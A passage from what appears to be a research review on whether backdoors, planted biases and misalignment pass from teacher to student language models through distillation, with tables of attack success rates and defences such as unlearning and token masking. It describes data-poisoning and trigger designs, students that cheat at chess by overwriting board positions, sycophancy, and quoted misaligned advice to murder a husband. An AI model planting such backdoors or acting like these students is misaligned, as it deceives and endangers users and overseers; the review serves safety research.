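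The Qwen student's attack success rate of 63.3% overstates how much of the backdoor transferred, because the student also complied with 45.3% of harmful requests when no trigger was present. The trigger therefore adds only 18 points, compared with 94 in the teacher, and it adds nothing in the Mistral student. These two students mostly acquired, or already had, a general tendency to comply with harmful requests.

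The students can't simply have copied this willingness to comply without the trigger from the teachers' visible behaviour, since the teachers rarely did so. Perhaps the backdoor passed to the students but no longer needed the trigger. Or perhaps distillation on Alpaca would have eroded these students' refusals regardless of the teacher, as training on Dolly did for Budathoki and colleagues' Qwen student. Mistral may also have complied this often before distillation. A control student distilled from a clean teacher for each pair would help separate these explanations, but De Muri and colleagues report clean-teacher results only for Llama 3.

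The French backdoor transferred much more cleanly. In all three students, the trigger raised the rate of French responses by 48 to 65 points, and few responses were in French without it. One likely reason is that the French backdoor affects ordinary prompts. When an Alpaca instruction contains one of the trigger words, the teacher's probability of starting in French may rise a little, and the student is trained directly on that change. The other backdoor affects only harmful requests, so a trigger word in a request for a recipe changes the teacher's answer much less. The students had also been through safety training that discouraged complying with harmful requests, but none of their training discouraged responding in French.

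This makes the French backdoor good evidence that a conditional behaviour can survive distillation, even across model families, but weaker evidence about how often dangerous backdoors would survive.

### Sampled text and full probabilities

De Muri and colleagues gave every student the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues tested whether written answers also carry a backdoor by training students on the same 3,000 examples, using either the teacher's written answers or its probabilities. The examples were either answers to Dolly questions or continued lists of numbers. The teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse ordinary requests, but the training data never contained the full trigger.

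The researchers tried four triggers. The most effective followed De Muri and colleagues' design and used words that are common in the distillation data. These are the percentages of triggered requests that each student refused:

| Student | Before | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
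| Gemma 4B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Training the student on the teacher's text transferred almost none of the backdoor, while training it on the teacher's probabilities on Dolly transferred a great deal of it. A hypothetical example shows why. If a single trigger word raised the teacher's chance of beginning a refusal from 0.1% to 1%, the teacher would write only about three refusals across 300 prompts containing that word, but the increase would appear in its probabilities on all 300.

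Smaller students inherited less, but this may not be an effect of size alone. Only the larger student in each family started from the parameters the teacher had before its backdoor training. Most of the experiments were also single training runs.

The students refused only 4% to 6% of requests without the trigger, so they had learned to refuse under some condition, but it may not have been the teacher's. Inserting the trigger words makes a request ungrammatical, and some students replied that they did not understand the question. Others picked out the inserted word and said it made the request invalid. Mansurov and colleagues did not insert any other words for comparison, so the students may partly have learned to refuse garbled requests.

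Counting refusals also misses a change in the students trained on text. Mansurov and colleagues measured the probability each student gave to the teacher's fixed refusal sentence after a triggered request. For Gemma 4B, the average probability per token was about 4% before distillation, 25% after training on Dolly text and 56% after training on probabilities. The study had no control student, so it is unclear how much of the increase from 4% to 25% came from the backdoor.

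The other three triggers were rarer, but they also transferred to students trained on the teacher's probabilities on Dolly, with refusal rates of 7% to 17% in the Qwen students and 17% to 46% in the Gemma students. This conflicts with the six failures in De Muri and colleagues' first experiment, which also used full probabilities. The planted behaviour may again explain the difference. These teachers refused 2% to 5.5% of ordinary requests even without a trigger, so their probabilities on Dolly probably contained traces of the planted refusal. A backdoor that affects only harmful requests leaves fewer traces in those probabilities.

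By contrast, knowledge of a test did pass from teacher to student through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained the teacher on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and distilled it into the smallest Qwen model through lists of numbers. The student's score rose from 50.0% to 56.3%, while a control student's score fell to 47.4%. With Dolly text, the student scored 57.3% and the control scored 49.2%. This fits the prediction from subliminal learning theory that broad changes pass more easily than conditional ones.

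The students may not have learned scientific knowledge from the teacher, though. The teacher had learned to answer each question with a single letter, and the test scored students on the probability they gave to each letter. Part of the gain could come from getting better at this format. The Gemma students, which started with higher scores, gained less than one point from text.

### A backdoor in lists of numbers

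Three thousand examples may have been too few. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French if a prompt mentioned a woman's name and in English otherwise. The copies then continued lists of numbers, and students with the same starting parameters learned to match the copies' probabilities on about 90,000 lists. The data contained no names or French.

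The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts containing women's names from the teachers' training data, and never on prompts with men's names or no name. With new women's names the rate was 20.2%, so the students had learned something about the category and not just a list of names. The teachers' rate was about 95%. Individual students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

Training on sampled text also worked, but it took 4.5 million lists. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The 4.5 million lists are 1,500 times as much data as Mansurov and colleagues used, so their failure with text does not mean that the text contained no signal. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that sampling noise can hide a trait that is visible in the probabilities.

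Dubiński and colleagues made transfer more likely by keeping only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher and by training both models through a small add-on in their attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated the test with add-ons of different sizes, and the backdoor transferred best with fairly small ones. It did not transfer at any learning rate when all the student's parameters were trained. Mansurov and colleagues also trained all parameters, which may be another reason their number lists transferred so little.

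In a related experiment, a broader tendency passed to students more readily. Dubiński and colleagues steered a larger Qwen model to cheat at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the pieces' positions. Students trained to match its probabilities on 100,000 lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. This rate is only loosely comparable with the one in the French experiment, which used different models and training.

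### Prompts that contain the trigger

If an attacker can add prompts containing the trigger to the distillation data, the teacher's responses to them will show the backdoor behaviour, and the student will be trained on those responses. Sumit and colleagues studied this using teachers that give a fixed refusal whenever a rare string appears. They distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters into students of 0.5 to 1 billion. Of the 3,000 prompts, 150 contained the trigger.

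They also tested each model with six other strings of the same length. If $A$ is the refusal rate with the real trigger and $C_1, \dots, C_6$ are the rates with the other strings, the model's selectivity is

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j.$$

Selectivity is near 1 when the model refuses only in response to the trigger, and near 0 when it reacts no more to the trigger than to other odd strings. The researchers also trained students without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts.

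| Trigger position | Family | Teacher | Distilled student | Student with no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | Qwen | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| End of prompt | Llama | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| End of prompt | Gemma | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Random | Qwen | 0.45 | -0.03 | -0.01 |
| Random | Llama | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Random | Gemma | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the 150 examples were enough to teach the Llama and Gemma students a backdoor without a teacher, and it was nearly as selective as the one they learned with a teacher. Checking the teacher would not have protected these students, and an evaluator who looked only at the distilled student would have wrongly concluded that it inherited its backdoor from the teacher.

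The small Qwen student did need the teacher. It refused 95% of triggered prompts after distillation on the teacher's probabilities, 62% after training on the teacher's text, and about 10% without a teacher. The last two cases used the same triggered examples, so the difference between them must have come from the teacher's ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a related model learns these answers more easily than human ones, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few triggered examples.

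A student's backdoor can also activate under different conditions from its teacher's. The Qwen teacher refused 99% of prompts that ended in any of the other strings, while its student refused 44%. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of a prompt also reacted to it in the middle in 44% to 89% of cases, compared with only 10% to 14% for their students. Testing such a student with the trigger in the wrong place would make it appear to have no backdoor.

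In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, selectivity was almost exactly zero in every family when none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger. This seems to contradict Mansurov and colleagues, who found that backdoors with rare triggers passed to students even though the triggers never appeared in the data. But Sumit and colleagues counted only responses that began with the teacher's exact sentence, and Mansurov and colleagues' students also scored zero by exact matching. Sumit and colleagues could therefore have missed paraphrased refusals, and Mansurov and colleagues could have mistaken a reaction to garbled text for a backdoor.

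### Leaks and biases that need no trigger

A student can also learn a backdoor's behaviour without learning to depend on the trigger. In an informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the teacher learned to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with a particular trigger word. Students then trained on the teacher's answers to prompts without that word, after a filter had removed anything related to owls. When asked for their favourite animal, these students named the owl more often than control students, whether or not the prompt included the trigger. Including the trigger seemed to make them less likely to name the owl.

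The teacher's backdoor probably affected its answers even without the trigger. The filter removed 3% to 5% of the backdoored teacher's answers, compared with 1% to 2% of a normal teacher's, and some of the backdoored teacher's answers explicitly mentioned owls. The students could therefore have learned the behaviour as a weak general preference. The experiment was small, but it shows how someone who checks only for the teacher's trigger could miss a change in the student.

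An attacker may not need a trigger. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted advertisements for an invented shop in the training data of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They distilled this model into a 2-billion-parameter student using 5,000 of the teacher's answers to ten kinds of task.

In one version, the advertisement appeared in 50 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples, spread over many tasks. The teacher then advertised the shop in 69.2% of its answers to the ten distillation tasks, and the student in 73.6%. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the rate rose from 5.6% in the teacher to 33.4% in the student. The increase was larger for some teachers and students from different model families. With a Qwen teacher and a Gemma student, the rate on these unfamiliar tasks rose from 1.6%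 to 46.8%.

This growth is fairly simple to explain. The advertisement appeared in 0.5% of the teacher's training examples but in about 69% (roughly 3,500) of the answers the student learned from, so the student was trained much more heavily to include advertising in any answer. This explanation doesn't require subliminal signals, and the transfer across model families suggests that the student learned mainly from the visible text.

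In another version, the attacker wanted the advertisement only in summaries of product reviews and planted 25 examples. The student advertised in 76.9% of these summaries, compared with 69.4% for the teacher, and neither model advertised on other tasks. The three runs varied enough that this difference could be chance, but students also exceeded their teachers with phishing links, insecure code and other planted biases. Training students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text added at most 4 points.

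The second version resembles a backdoor whose trigger is a type of task. It transferred easily through text because the distillation data included hundreds of review summaries, and the teacher displayed the behaviour in most of them. A careful reader of those summaries might have noticed the shop. The automatic filters that Chaudhari and colleagues tried on the teacher's training data did not detect the planted examples.

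### Distillation as a way to remove unwanted behaviour

In De Muri and colleagues' first experiment, the students hardly reacted to the triggers, so distillation could help someone clean a model without knowing what its triggers are. But the French backdoors and Mansurov and colleagues' results show that a developer cannot count on this, especially when training on full probabilities.

A developer who does know the trigger can use distillation more directly, by training the student to ignore it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. A frozen copy of the backdoored model serves as the teacher and receives only clean prompts. The student starts as another copy, receives each prompt both with and without the trigger, and learns to give the teacher's clean answer in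 both cases. This requires neither a clean model nor correct answers to the prompts. *TMT* (2026) applies the same idea to models that control robots, pairing camera views with and without the trigger.

Distillation can also help remove a dangerous ability. Developers can suppress an ability with a technique called unlearning, but a little further training often restores it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, suppressed its Korean, and distilled it into a new model with random starting parameters. When they tried to restore the Korean in both models, the distilled student relearned it much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They got similar results when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and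 subtract.

The result also depended on the student's starting parameters. In a separate test, the researchers took the original model, which knew Korean, and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never learned the language. The student's outputs became almost identical to the teacher's, yet it relearned Korean quickly. A student trained from random parameters with the same teacher did not relearn it quickly. Matching a safe teacher's behaviour can therefore leave a student's own hidden abilities in place.

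Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model's parameters $\theta$ and repairing them by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ controls how much of the original model remains. More damage makes the ability harder to restore but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation.

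Most developers of small models avoid this expense by starting from a pretrained student. Distillation may then fail to transfer some of what was hidden in the teacher, but it does not protect against abilities or backdoors the student already had.

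## Experiments with a teacher made unsafe by a measured amount

A teacher can also be unsafe in general, without any trigger. To test whether a student inherits this, researchers deliberately damage a teacher's safety, have it produce harmless training data, and compare a student trained on that data with a control. The teacher and student usually start as copies of the same model, which is the case the subliminal learning theorem covers best.

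### Numbers and reasoning from a misaligned teacher

Cloud and colleagues' original study of subliminal learning included an experiment of this kind, with a teacher trained on insecure code, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Subliminal Learning*. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explain in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) that a model trained only to write code with security flaws can go on to endorse extremist politics or rule by AI. Researchers call such a model misaligned, meaning it gives harmful answers even to ordinary questions.

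The teacher continued lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining lists still gave misaligned answers more often, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes a second test, in which the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems. The reasoning looked correct, and the researchers filtered out explicit signs of misalignment. Students trained on it also became misaligned, while control students of aligned teachers did not.

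Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026) takes its title from a student model's advice to a user who was fed up with their husband. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed eliminating humanity.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the filters had missed some meaningful references to the teachers' traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify the ones associated with a trait. A failed transfer between different models is probably better evidence for his view. Brodsky reports that a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano picked up a trait from numbers the first had written, but Qwen2.5 did not. If the filter had left references that any language model could understand, Qwen2.5 should have picked up the trait too.

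Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measured how the effect grows with the amount of training data. They instructed a teacher to be evil, had it write lists of numbers, and tested its students on 300 prompts. Language models judged 2.0% of the control student's answers unsafe. The rate was 10.7% for a student trained on 10,000 lists, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000. Human annotators who did not know which student wrote each answer put the last figure at 38.0%.

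Growth was less regular in *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), where students' sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear, jumped at about 250 examples and then levelled off. Adding clean data does not reliably dilute the effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that data from a modified teacher can have almost no effect alone but create a backdoor once similar clean data is added.

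### Refusal weakened in five steps

Konig and colleagues varied the damage to the teacher instead of the amount of data. They weakened refusal in a Llama 2 model and a Qwen2.5 model by subtracting between 0.05 and 0.25 times the refusal direction from the activations at eight successive layers. At each of the five settings, the teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student trained for three passes on the usable answers. GPT-4.1 judged the teachers' and students' responses to 100 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent and the transfer ratio.

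| Amount subtracted | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 6 | | 1 | 2 | |
| 0.05 | 5 | 7 | 1.00 | 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | -0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

For the Qwen student at 0.20, for example, the ratio is

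$$\tau = \frac{41 - 6}{83 - 4} = \frac{35}{79} = 0.44.$$

Only the teacher's steering differed between this student and its control, so the experiment is good evidence that the damaged teacher caused most of the 35-point increase. The Qwen student also became less safe at every step, which would be unlikely if the differences came from chance variation in training.

The Llama student hardly changed until its teacher was almost completely compromised. Konig and colleagues call this a sharp threshold and suggest that Llama's stronger safety training resists the teacher's influence up to a point. They argue that a weak signal in the training data can't explain the threshold, because Qwen students inherited the fault at the same mild settings. But at the two mildest settings, Qwen's increases over its control were only one and six prompts out of 100, which could easily be chance. The same setting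 also damages the two models by different amounts.

The contrast is clearer at the middle setting. Llama's teacher complied with 45% of requests and its student with 5%, while Qwen's teacher complied with 59% and its student with 25%. At the next setting, Llama's student inherited a quarter of the damage. The same share at the middle setting would have led it to comply with about 13% of requests, so it probably did inherit proportionally less from a moderately damaged teacher.

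A threshold is less certain. The Llama student's attack success rate rose from 5% to 25% at the step where its teacher's rose from 45% to 94%, and the researchers tested nothing in between. A steep but smooth curve would fit the results equally well. Attack success rates can also hide gradual changes, as sampled answers did in Feng's cat experiment. Measuring the probability of refusal and training several students at each setting would help settle this.

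The experiment also doesn't control for the general effects of steering. Subtracting a large vector can disrupt a model in many ways, and at the strongest setting 19% of the Llama teacher's test outputs were degenerate. Training on answers from a teacher disrupted in some other way might also have weakened the student's refusals. Konig and colleagues suggest testing this by steering a teacher in a random direction. Qwen produced no degenerate outputs, so this objection applies less to its results, but they also depend on a single judge.

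The student may also have learned from differences that a reader could see in the teacher's answers. The prompts were harmless, but the researchers filtered the answers only for repetition and failed generation. For example, a teacher with weakened refusals might leave out warnings when it answers a question about medicines, and a student could copy that habit directly. This would help explain why 1,000 examples were enough, when subliminal learning from numbers usually takes tens of thousands.

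### The same teacher with three training methods

Askin and colleagues tested whether the training method affects how much misalignment a student inherits. They trained each teacher on 4,100 harmful answers of one of twelve kinds, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. The kinds covered three subjects and four tasks. The students started from the same original model as their teachers and trained on 240 harmless prompts, with up to five answers to each.

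For sequence and logit distillation, a language model scored the teacher's answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the researchers kept only the answers that scored at least 60. On-policy distillation used the same prompts and the usual token scores.

The tests counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. They left refusals out of the calculation, so these rates measure bad answers to ordinary questions and can't be compared directly with the rates of compliance in Konig and colleagues' experiment. The average rates over all twelve kinds of test, in per cent, were:

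| Model | Teacher | Sequence distillation | On-policy distillation | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 36.0 |

Sequence distillation transferred the least in all three models, which fits the earlier results on backdoors and number lists. These figures come from the best of several learning rates for each method, so an ordinary training run might transfer less.

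The on-policy result is more surprising, because the student never sees the teacher's text or its full probabilities. Askin and colleagues tested whether training only reinforced the few misaligned answers the student wrote. They removed those answers before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the data, but the students became just as misaligned. For Llama, the misalignment rate was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it. The teacher's scores on acceptable answers therefore seem enough to shift the student's general tendencies.

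The more misaligned the teacher was overall, the more misaligned its student became. These are the rates for Llama, grouped by the task on which the teacher learned to give harmful answers:

| Teacher's harmful training | Teacher | Sequence distillation | On-policy distillation | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 22.7 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 18.6 |
| Critiques | 56.7 | 28.4 | 41.3 | 40.4 |
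| Advice | 59.6 | 33.7 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| Tutoring | 69.4 | 41.5 | 59.2 | 54.9 |

OLMo's students follow the same order. This is weaker evidence about dose than the five steering levels, because the teachers differ in what they learned as well as how much. But it suggests that a student's risk depends on how unsafe its teacher is overall, even when the teacher's harmful training was narrow.

The training prompts were harmless but similar to the tests. They covered subjects such as addiction, mental health and personal finance, and the researchers chose a third of them because they left plenty of room for a harmful answer. One was about being fed up with one's husband. An answer can also score 60 for alignment and still contain somewhat careless advice. With logit distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to harmful continuations it did not write. Much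 of this transfer may therefore be ordinary imitation.

### What the teacher and the data each contribute

Mathematics problems offer a cleaner test because their answers leave little room for bad advice. Askin and colleagues distilled Llama on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared the students with those trained on the broader prompts. They tested both groups on medical and sports questions, where the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

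| Method | Broad prompts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Logit distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

Sequence distillation transferred about 66% of the teacher's added misalignment through the broad prompts and 25% through mathematics, measured from the original model's rate. The mathematics students inherited much less even though they were trained on six times as many answers and for twice as many steps. Even 25% is substantial for data that has nothing to do with medicine or sport.

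This comparison would be stronger with a control student that learned mathematics from an unmodified teacher, because De Muri and colleagues found that distillation on mathematics made students less safe even when the teacher was clean. Distillation on mathematics seems less likely to have had that effect here, since Askin and colleagues report that an aligned teacher restored alignment with every data source they tried.

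The researchers also used logit distillation on answers the teacher had not written, to separate the effect of its probabilities from the effect of its text. On 2,000 mathematics problems, students averaged 28.0% misaligned answers after training on the teacher's solutions and 21.8% after training on the dataset's own solutions. In the second case, the misalignment could only have come through the teacher's probabilities. Distillation on carefully checked text can therefore still pass on a fault if the probabilities come from an unsafe model.

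Another test used two Qwen teachers that had learned different faults, one from medical tutoring and the other from sports summaries. The researchers swapped the models that wrote the training answers but still trained each student on its own teacher's probabilities. Students of the tutoring teacher averaged 52.8% misaligned answers when their own teacher wrote the text and 51.7% when the other model did. Students of the summary teacher averaged 16.4% and 12.8%. The pattern of results across different kinds of test also matched the teacher that supplied the probabilities.

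Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher sets the direction of the change and the data controls its size. The evidence that the teacher sets the direction is strong, although logit distillation makes this likely from the start because it trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on any text. The teacher also affects the size, since the two teachers produced students with very different amounts of misalignment from the same text. Changing the prompts made a much bigger difference than changing which model wrote the answers.

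### Repairing a student with an aligned teacher

If imitation makes a student more like its teacher, a safe teacher should be able to repair an unsafe student. Askin and colleagues started with students trained on harmful answers and used the original, aligned model as the teacher. After distillation on the broad prompts, the share of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen. All three training methods restored alignment to near the original level in Llama and OLMo.

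The repair worked even when the training text was harmful. The researchers trained each student on 800 of the examples that had made it misaligned, this time to match the aligned teacher's probabilities. Llama's rate fell to 3.3% and Qwen's to 0.4%. At each position in a harmful answer, the student learned what the aligned teacher would probably write next, which might be a warning or a correction.

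The misaligned teachers never made their students as misaligned as they were, while the aligned teacher restored its students' alignment almost completely. Askin and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had extensive safety training before the researchers made them misaligned. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the researchers filtered out the misaligned teachers' worst answers but kept all of the aligned teacher's. The misalignment was also easy to undo without distillation, since ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers of almost any one of the twelve kinds brought it close to zero.

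This repair requires a trusted teacher, and here that teacher was the student's own starting point. A developer who only wanted a safe model could more easily go back to that version. Distillation would be more useful if the student had also learned something worth keeping, but the repair results measure only misalignment, so they don't show how much of that learning would survive. They also don't rule out hidden faults. In the Korean experiment, a student that matched a safe teacher's outputs almost exactly still relearned the suppressed language quickly.

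### Training add-ons, system prompts and size

Konig and colleagues, Askin and colleagues and Dong and colleagues all trained their students through small LoRA add-ons, which may have made the faults easier to transfer. The evidence for this is mixed and comes from comparisons that did not measure safety. Blank and colleagues found an increase in animal preferences over the original model only when students were trained with both an add-on and an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. But in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a Qwen model that handles images kept most of the effect when the add-on's rank rose from 8 to 256, and students trained without an add-on still produced cats more often than the original model.

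Safety tests can also miss an inherited trait if they use a different system prompt from training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a student was trained under Qwen's default system prompt on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers. With an empty system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. If inherited misalignment behaves similarly, a student could seem safe in the developer's tests but become less safe when a user restores the training prompt.

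Researchers damaged all these teachers deliberately, and most of them severely. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed Cloud and colleagues' study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he considers accidents more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. An accidental fault that got past a company's safety tests would probably be milder than most of the faults in these experiments, and its effect on a student would be hard to detect. With the Qwen teacher at 23%, the student complied with 12% of harmful requests and its control with 6%. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 350 test prompts per student, not 100.

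The students were also the same size as their teachers and started from the same parameters, unlike most small models distilled from larger ones. Subliminal learning occurred mainly between copies of the same model, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on Cloud and colleagues' study. This fits Tang and colleagues' weak results across model sizes. A smaller student would therefore probably inherit less through hidden signals than these students did, though it could still copy careless advice from the teacher's answers.

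## Experiments across model families, with filtered data and later safety training

Developers often distil from a teacher in another model family, keep only its good answers, and give the student more safety training afterwards. Each of these steps might keep the student from ending up with the teacher's unsafe tendencies. Earlier attempts to pass traits between different base models by training the student on lists of numbers mostly failed, but recent experiments with ordinary answers have had more success.

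### Correct science answers from a careless teacher

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B that weigh human safety differently against operational goals. They trained both to complete the same 22 sentences, including one about a change with a two per cent chance of injuring someone. The harm-avoiding version learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to treat two per cent as low enough.

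They tested the models on ManagerBench, where a model runs an operation and must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. In one scenario, an AI managing a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The original Qwen model avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. The three models did not differ significantly in general ability or in how often they refused harmful requests.

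All three then answered science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept the 6,943 questions that every version had answered correctly, so the students trained on identical questions with only correct answers, and on no harmful requests or refusals. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Those distilled from the original Qwen model served as controls. Tang and Yen repeated the procedure with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as the teacher. The table shows the percentage of the time each student avoided harm, and the gap between the students of the two altered teachers.

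| Teacher | Student | Before | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
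| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

With Qwen teachers, all three students shifted towards their teacher's attitude. In the delivery scenario, both Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, citing other companies' acceptance of such risks, while the other student prioritized the pedestrians.

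Tang and Yen trained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students twice more with different random seeds. For both models, the gap in the table was the largest of the three runs. The average gaps were still large, at 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 19.6 for Granite.

Distillation from the original teacher made all three students much more careful, but the students of the harm-accepting teacher missed most or all of that improvement. Measured against the original teacher's students, the transfer ratio is about 0.57 for Qwen2.5, 0.65 for Granite and 0.24 for Ministral. A developer who compared the harm-accepting teacher's students only with their own earlier behaviour would have noticed little, because Qwen2.5 avoided harm 4 points less often than before distillation and the other two avoided it more often.

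Mistral teachers had a much weaker effect. The two Mistral versions, at 48.0% and 21.2%, were nearly as far apart as the two Qwen versions, so a lack of contrast between them doesn't explain the weaker effect. Ministral inherited little from its Mistral teacher, even though both come from the same company. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause, and developers have no obvious way to predict which teacher-student pairs will transfer a tendency.

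The altered teachers had no consistent effect on how often the students refused requests from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. This doesn't show that changes in refusals fail to transfer, because the teachers themselves refused about equally often. Distillation still changed how often the students refused. After learning from the original Qwen teacher, Qwen2.5 complied with 48.9% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 34.1%, while the other two students complied less often than before.

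The tendency also passed through on-policy distillation from the Qwen teachers. Granite uses a different tokenizer from the teachers, so the researchers compared its probabilities with theirs over the shortest stretches of text that begin and end at token boundaries in both tokenizers. Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher as scorer and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding teacher. For Granite, the rates were 33.4% and 42.5%.

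These gaps are smaller than those from sequence distillation, although Askin and colleagues found that on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment. Tang and Yen used a tenth of the learning rate for on-policy training and did not tune it, so their results don't settle which method is riskier.

### Masking and rewriting the teacher's answers

Tang and Yen next tried to remove the signal from the Qwen teachers' answers. They looked for divergence tokens, which can carry a trait because they mark where the two teachers would write different words. About 2% of the tokens qualified, including "how", "spread" and "rather" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and "hold" and "outcome" in the other's, so a reader looking for dangerous language would have found nothing.

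The researchers retrained the students with these positions left out of the loss. For comparison, they also retrained them with the same number of randomly chosen positions left out instead.

| Student | Positions left out | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| | Random | 58.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| | Divergence tokens | 51.3 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
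| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5 | 28.1 | 23.5 |
| | Random | 53.6 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| | Divergence tokens | 46.3 | 36.8 | 9.5 |

Masking the divergence tokens closed 29% of the gap for Qwen2.5 and 59% for Granite, without a significant loss of accuracy on science questions. For Qwen2.5, however, the gap shrank almost entirely because the harm-avoiding teacher's student became less careful. The harm-accepting teacher's student, which is the one a developer would want to improve, hardly improved. Qwen2.5's remaining gap of 19.6 points is also within the range of its three ordinary training runs, the lowest of which was 18.7. Granite's remaining gap of 9.5 points is well below its lowest ordinary gap of 16.7, so masking probably did help there.

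Masking also requires a second version of the teacher with a different attitude. A developer who downloads a teacher without knowing what is wrong with it may have no suitable version to compare it with.

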